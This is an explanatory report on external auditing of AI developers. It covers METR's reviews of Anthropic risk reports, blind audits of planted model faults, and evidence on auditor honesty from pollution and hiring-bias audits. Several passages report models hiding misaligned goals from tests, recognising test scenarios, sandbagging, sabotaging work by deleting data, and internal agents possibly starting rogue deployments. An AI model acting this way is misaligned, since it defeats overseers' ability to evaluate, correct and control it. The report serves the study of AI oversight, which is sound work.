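In February 2026 Anthropic made much the same claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the company shared five passages cut from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR sent its comments, Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed it again.

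METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised report. Two significant and 6 minor issues from the first review do not appear in the second. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had attributed the danger of misaligned goals mainly to reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also produce them. METR recommends the first review because it shows the report as METR received it. Readers who saw only the second would find a report with fewer faults and would not learn how much METR had contributed to the improvement.

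Both reviews agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main sub-claims, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

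METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR could reasonably consider this evidence in March, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model.

Some of what Anthropic told METR in private raised METR's confidence, and some lowered it. Anthropic disclosed that its test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological faults, and that the true score was probably lower than the worrying result it had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

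Anthropic labelled four of its five redactions as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought the redactions were justified but disputed some details. It thought that one of the four contained commercially sensitive material that wasn't intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review but didn't, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed.

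### A survey of 16 employees

The third review, published in May 2026, is the most critical. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. The company reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not replace entry-level researchers at Anthropic, and that the automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had already become too easy for the models, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

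METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected most strongly to the answer choices given to employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both choose that answer, but only the first would support Anthropic's claim.

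This evidence would score close to 0 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, because all 16 employees would choose the lowest answer whether they all believed the chance was 2% or all believed it was 40%. A survey of 1,600 people would have the same fault, which may be why METR rated the small sample as only a minor issue. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

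Five of the 16 initially chose an answer above the lowest. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that they had been strongly pressured, but it received only summaries of the conversations. A more basic problem is that Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, so an employee who had misread the question and underestimated the model would have had no chance to reconsider.

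Anthropic then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". This was a small misstatement, because one of the five had never directly answered the question again. According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the danger level at issue, its opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in" that level, and the key question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had also learned from its own randomised trials of AI and programmers' productivity that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that employees could estimate how much better a model would perform with improved tools.

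Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic considered only full automation, but AI might speed up research enormously before then, for example by writing all the code, running every experiment and analysing the results while people choose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted evidence comparing the fields.

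The executive summary of the original review states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so during months of public use. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Here METR judged a claim true but the developer's assurance of it inadequate. The second finding is more useful for deciding how far to trust the next rating, but a reader told only that an outside reviewer "agreed with Anthropic's risk rating" would miss it. Anthropic again had a veto and did not use it. METR also prepared an updated review, which left out the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

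### METR's own assessment of four companies

In each of these reviews, METR responded to a claim that Anthropic had chosen. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose and answered its own question, which was whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, wrote a private report for each company, and then published one report about all four. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

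Under this design, a developer can't avoid a question by leaving it out of its claims, as it can when outsiders review its risk report. METR also looked at each company's internal use of AI, which a review of one released model can miss. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

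The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish, and until they had approved its publication they could leave the project without an announcement. If the company with the worst results had left, the report would have covered only the others and looked more favourable. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering statements that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

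### The dispute over a factor of two

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research, which had previously been whether Claude could replace a junior researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company would now meet the threshold if it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI was a plausible cause.

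In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

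METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with 1.97. But when a threshold is at 2, a reader's view of the company could easily depend on whether the estimate is 1.4 or 1.97, so accountants would consider the missing detail material.

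In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have discovered the difference between the two versions.

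Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much shallower review of another part of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The statement that METR "reviewed the August report" could therefore refer to either this review or the deeper one.

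On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six-member team had company hardware and a workspace, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis. The company could still redact non-public information.

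### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

On the same day as its critical review, METR published its own measurement of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The work's duration would fit the lowest AI Assurance Level, though METR saw far more than that level requires. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

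METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
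| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

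The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can check how the rate was calculated and how much it depends on the method. However, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic removed the reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the company removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which might show whether progress will keep accelerating. The public has to trust METR's judgement on both points.

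A reader can roughly estimate how much to trust METR's judgment about evidence that was redacted. Suppose the published evidence alone would make the reader 60% sure of a conclusion, and METR, having seen everything, is 90% sure. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that METR misjudged the hidden evidence, and would fall back on 60% in that case, the reader should be 84% sure (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%). The percentages are invented, but they show that a heavily redacted report can still be informative and that the reader's confidence depends on the reviewer's reliability.

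If other experts had the full evidence, they could look for mistakes and reduce that one-in-five doubt. Their checking matters here because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The redactions in October 2025 did much less harm, because they were small and left most of the argument visible. In either case, readers need to know whether the conclusion would still hold if the hidden evidence were wrong, and they can tell little about that from the number of redacted lines.

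In the first week of November, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report and the threshold's wording that the company had already crossed it. METR's estimate can't confirm or refute this conclusion, because its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes speeds both below and above 2.

### Reviews at other developers

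All the reviews of company risk reports on METR's *Updates* page are of Anthropic's reports. The nearest equivalents for OpenAI are a methodology review for gpt-oss and evaluations of particular models before release, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In the gpt-oss review, METR recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments and described how the company responded.

METR also used an assurance checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato said the organisation redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions, and described the publication as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". METR has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it set the question in those pilots, so they did not check the developers' own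 reports.

### How close these reviews came to audits

The reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly resemble attestation engagements, in which an outsider judges a claim the developer has made. METR's own assessments resemble direct engagements, in which the outsider does the measuring.

| METR's work | Closest form | Main difference from a full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Attestation | METR took many answers on trust and interviewed one employee |
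| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Attestation | Anthropic supplied most of the internal evidence and could veto the review |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Attestation | METR saw only summaries of the survey follow-ups, and Anthropic could veto the review |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Direct engagement | Companies could leave silently and chose which secrets METR could publish |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Neither | METR read Anthropic's report without gathering evidence of its own |
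| Automated research, November 2026 | Attestation | "Low" risk has no agreed measure |
| Acceleration, November 2026 | Direct engagement | Readers can't see most of the key evidence |

None of these reviews gives a conclusion with a stated level of assurance, as an accountant would. Accountants also need suitable criteria, and those barely exist for this subject. In March, METR complained that Anthropic had never specified how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

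The commissioning also differed from that of a normal audit, which someone other than management usually arranges on behalf of the people who rely on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

These cases show that an outside reviewer can find real faults. METR's questions led to a corrected answer about training, and its reviewers noticed a miscounted survey response and a public statement that was less candid than the private one. But nobody knows how many other errors the reports contained, so we can't tell from the reviews whether METR caught nearly all of the errors or one in ten.

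The same limitation applies to METR's agreement that the risk was low for Opus 4 and 4.1, for Opus 4.6 (twice), and for the July 2026 models. The risk may really have been low each time, or METR may have been too lenient. The absence of a catastrophe so far can't show which is true. These reviews all concern one developer that chose to cooperate, so they give little indication of what a reviewer would find at a company with something to hide.

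## Experiments on whether auditors find and report faults

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer because they have either measured it separately or planted the fault themselves. They can therefore count the faults an auditor misses, which is not possible in METR's reviews.

An auditor has to find a fault and then report it. If an auditor finds 90% of false claims but reports only a third of those, customers hear about 30% of the false claims. They would be better off with a less skilled auditor who finds half and reports them all. Failing to find faults and failing to report them need different remedies, because better tools and more access can help an auditor find faults but are no use if the auditor keeps quiet to please a client.

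### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on reporting comes from audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

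Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected 233 for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old rules. The new arrangement made four changes:

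- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover the cost of taking the readings.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

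Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in both groups. At plants under the old rules, auditors had reported 93% of readings for particles from boiler chimneys as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as just under the limit (at least three quarters of it), but only 19% of the repeated readings fell in that range.

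The results for all pollutants together were similar:

| | Old rules | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False passes (the difference) | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | About 65% | About 14% |

The new arrangement reduced false passes by 81%. The last row is a rough calculation from the others that assumes auditors never reported a violation where there was none. On that assumption, auditors reported about a third of violations under the old rules and six out of seven under the new arrangement.

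Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new arrangement. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends heavily on a few extreme readings under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the regulator's penalties, because plants slightly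 over the limit rarely faced closure or disconnection from utilities, while those at more than ten times the limit usually did.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the group got all of them. Pay for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began and didn't jump at the other plants, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody re-checked their work, and re-checks would do less if a reputation for leniency still won clients. The experiment lasted two years, so it can't show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

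### Bias that auditors don't notice

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to accept the company's figures. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. The first group accepted the figures 29% of the time and the second 21%, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

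These percentages don't measure how often real auditors approve bad accounts, because the researchers chose borderline cases. The participants had reason to be careful. Their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Even so, an imaginary client who could not pay them affected their answers.

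A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to. Members of the public acted as buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company, which a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates averaged about $4 million below the experts' valuation.

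Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, and the form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But it suggests that paying auditors from a central pool might not be enough if they still think of the company as their client. Heavier penalties may not help much either, because people can't easily correct a bias they underestimate.

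This kind of bias can affect some AI audits more than others, because some depend more on the auditor's judgement. Deciding whether a catastrophe is unlikely enough requires many more judgements than counting leaked addresses.

### Blind audits of AI models

Researchers test whether auditors can find faults by training a model to have one and asking people who don't know what the fault is to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model that had a hidden goal related to reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing what the developer intended. Three of the four auditing teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

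Unlike human teams that have learned the answer, AI agents can repeat the exercise from scratch. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent solved it in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Anthropic had used the exercise to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

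Auditors did much worse in an exercise on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones, and another team tried to tell them apart. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and labelled all three honest ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

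The first team was trying to fool the auditors, and gave honest models odd habits to make them look suspicious. The exercise is therefore closer to auditing a dishonest developer than to looking for an accidental fault. Further training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, so an auditor who needs to know what a model can do may not have to work out whether it was sandbagging. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that this training may not work on a model that sandbags because of its own goals.

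A later exercise went far better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's internal audit on five models. Three sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide it. One researcher, working with an AI agent, classified all five models correctly within two hours.

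The AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It generated about 2,100 test conversations and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But it lost most of this evidence when it averaged its scores and wrote an overall summary. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An auditor who reads only the averages and summary could miss a fault that the auditor's tools have already found.

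The two exercises probably differ more in how hard the faults were to find than in how skilled the auditors were. Both exercises are also too small to give a reliable detection rate. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still have about a 5% chance of catching three out of three.

*AuditBench* is larger, with 56 models and 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Each attempt allowed ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was correct. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest.

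The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably find more faults. Access to better tools did not always help. The agent did not use one tool in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. Another tool reduced the success rate to 22%, partly because it made models confess to faults they didn't have. The best tools used only the models' text and outperformed those that examined internal activity. The deeper access at a higher AI Assurance Level therefore does not guarantee that an auditor will find more faults.

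Human auditors with newer AI tools also had difficulty in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). They examined records of AI safety research projects, half of which contained sabotage. They had the final report, the code, work logs and two AI-written audits. They could also use any AI agent released by June 2026 and as much computing power as they wanted, but had only 90 minutes per case. This task resembles checking a developer's research more closely than a conversation with a suspicious model would.

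| Exercise | Auditor | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three teams found the hidden goal | Not measured |
| Anthropic, same exercise | AI agents | 13% of single attempts succeeded; 42% when pooled | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues | Three or four people | One of five models correct, then two of five | All three honest models in the first phase |
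| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent | All five models correct | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | 35.5% of attempts succeeded; 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |

### False alarms and the size of a fair test

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an auditor that accuses every model will never miss a bad one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of an AI auditor on an ordinary model with no implanted quirk. After reading 50 answers to direct questions, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that the model had no quirk. With two other sets of instructions for the model, the auditor was right about half the time. Its usual mistake was to accuse the model of secretly trying to keep users engaged.

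If hidden goals are rare, most of such an auditor's accusations would be false, as with flags for rare leaks. A sensible reader would discount an accusation as vague as a hidden goal of keeping users engaged, but would then need another way to tell true accusations from false ones.

A fair test of an auditor needs sound models as well as faulty ones, and it must prevent the auditor from identifying the faulty ones through clues in the test setup. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI auditor questioned medical prediction models with planted flaws. The researchers made each flawed model answer in the same format as its clean version, and they recorded every query to see whether the auditor tried to look inside the testing software.

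The test must also be large enough. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor finds at least 80% of faults of a certain kind, the auditor would have to find 14 out of 14 such faults. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 48 person-hours per model over the two phases. At that pace, a test with 14 faulty models and 14 sound ones would take about 1,340 person-hours, or roughly eight months of work for one person. A body that certifies auditors could manage this. The test would provide a detection rate, which the AI Assurance Levels lack, but only for faults like those in the test.

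### How far the pollution results apply to AI

The Gujarat arrangement would work best for claims that somebody else can measure again. A second laboratory could repeat, without warning, a random 20% of an auditor's leak tests on the retailer's assistant. Two honest tests can give different counts, as they could in Gujarat, where pollution varied from day to day. But an auditor who regularly reported far fewer leaks than the second laboratory would still stand out.

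The arrangement would work less well for ratings of catastrophic risk, which nobody can measure. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second expert, they would have a reason to predict that expert's view instead of forming their own. Re-checks could cover the factual parts of the work, such as whether the auditor interviewed the people it listed and counted their answers correctly. That would catch a careless or dishonest auditor, but not one whose judgement is consistently too lenient.

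Planted faults could fill part of this gap. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered re-checks a good substitute in Gujarat. Planting a fault may be more practical with AI models, because researchers already do it for blind audits. A regulator could occasionally send an auditor a model with a known fault, disguised as a normal client's. That would test finding and reporting together, provided the auditor didn't realize it was a test. It would provide little evidence about how auditors handle kinds of fault that nobody has thought of planting.

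Honest reports also changed what plants did because the regulator punished the worst polluters. It disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Most AI audits so far have been voluntary, with no comparable penalty for a bad result. Customers and investors might punish a developer, but only if they see the report.

The supply of auditors differs too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI in January 2026. Many of these organisations specialise, for instance in deception or biological risks, so random assignment could easily give an investigation of a model's hidden goals to specialists in biological risks.

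### Who should choose and pay the auditor

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that most of the AI audits in its sample had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor was. This is partly because two thirds of the sample were concepts or proposals. Companies that use outside auditors normally choose the auditors themselves, as the six signatories of the White House accord will.

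There are reasonable arguments for letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. A developer that is free to refuse an audit is more likely to accept an auditor it trusts with its secrets. It can pick someone with the right expertise and keep them long enough to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that learning a client's business can be expensive, and suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit such cases. The company that creates the risk also pays for the audit, so no new public body is needed to collect and distribute the money.

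Concern for reputation could help keep auditors honest, since an auditor with many clients has a lot to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But this incentive was far too weak to make the old system work, and auditors still passed most violations. Reputation should matter more in a market with a few well-known auditors, though EY was well known when it approved Wirecard's accounts.

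A company can replace an auditor who reports more than it wants. Auditors who want more work can guess what the company prefers, so it doesn't have to offer a bribe or even complain. The laboratory experiments suggest that some auditors will favour the client without noticing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that competition for contracts could turn audits into "rubber stamping".

Depending on developers for access can put the same pressure on auditors as depending on them for money. Outside evaluators need developers' permission to examine future models, so even those that charge nothing have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, as METR acknowledged in its report on four developers. A central fund would not solve this problem unless auditors also had a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

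An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. The possible weaknesses in the table are mostly inferences, since hardly anyone has tested these payment arrangements.

| Who pays | Possible advantage | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore harms that their policies don't cover |
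| A fund run by a regulator | The auditor answers to the regulator, much as in Gujarat | The regulator may lack expertise or face political pressure |
| Business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors | They want accurate information about the systems they use | Each may hope that another customer will pay |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single company controls its own auditor's fee | An industry body running the scheme might favour its members |
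| A combination | One source of money can offset another's bias | Responsibility may become unclear |

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers insurers and regulators especially promising but doesn't recommend a particular model yet because there is so little evidence. In the meantime, it proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry.

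*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also recommends disclosure, and would have evaluators with a financial conflict step aside. It notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. An evaluator may have built a career on warning about AI, or on dismissing such warnings, and changing who pays the evaluator won't remove that conflict. The paper recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

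Disclosure is easy and tells readers when to be cautious, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Moore and colleagues' agents knew that their roles had influenced them but corrected for it far too little. The Gujarat package is better supported by evidence, and its most important feature for AI may be that plants could not dismiss their auditors. Under such a system, a developer could still pay for its audit, but somebody else would choose the auditor from a list of qualified ones, fix the fee in advance and have another laboratory repeat some of the tests.

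## How audit requirements have worked in practice

Two laws already require yearly audits of algorithms, and both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Both laws have produced public records of how companies, auditors and regulators behave once audits are compulsory, although lawmakers did not design either law for claims about advanced AI.

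### How many employers posted an audit

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

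In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a keen applicant might. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

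These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this applies to them, and two employers with the same software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That employer had complied, but an outsider couldn't have told it apart from one that was hiding an audit.

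Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

Some employers may also have paid for an audit and kept it private, as auditors interviewed for a companion study said their clients had done. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 wouldn't break Local Law 144, but it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer. Losing a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum penalty for one violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

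The published results fit this explanation. The audits that the students found reported 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study believed that many tools on the market score below that. One employer had taken down an audit that reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

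### What the posted audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers had also overwritten the previous year's audit with the new one, so only people who had saved the earlier audit could compare the two.

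Many of the audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring, even if it sets a much stricter pass mark than the others. The law also lets auditors use "test data" when real data is too scarce, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit can't reveal bias in the tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores.

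Missing information about applicants was more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's true selection rate would be 180 out of 600, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

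Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of worst-case calculation for the real audits. If all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group the ratio described, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and when they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An audit can therefore correctly report an acceptable ratio and still leave real doubt about whether the tool treats applicants equally.

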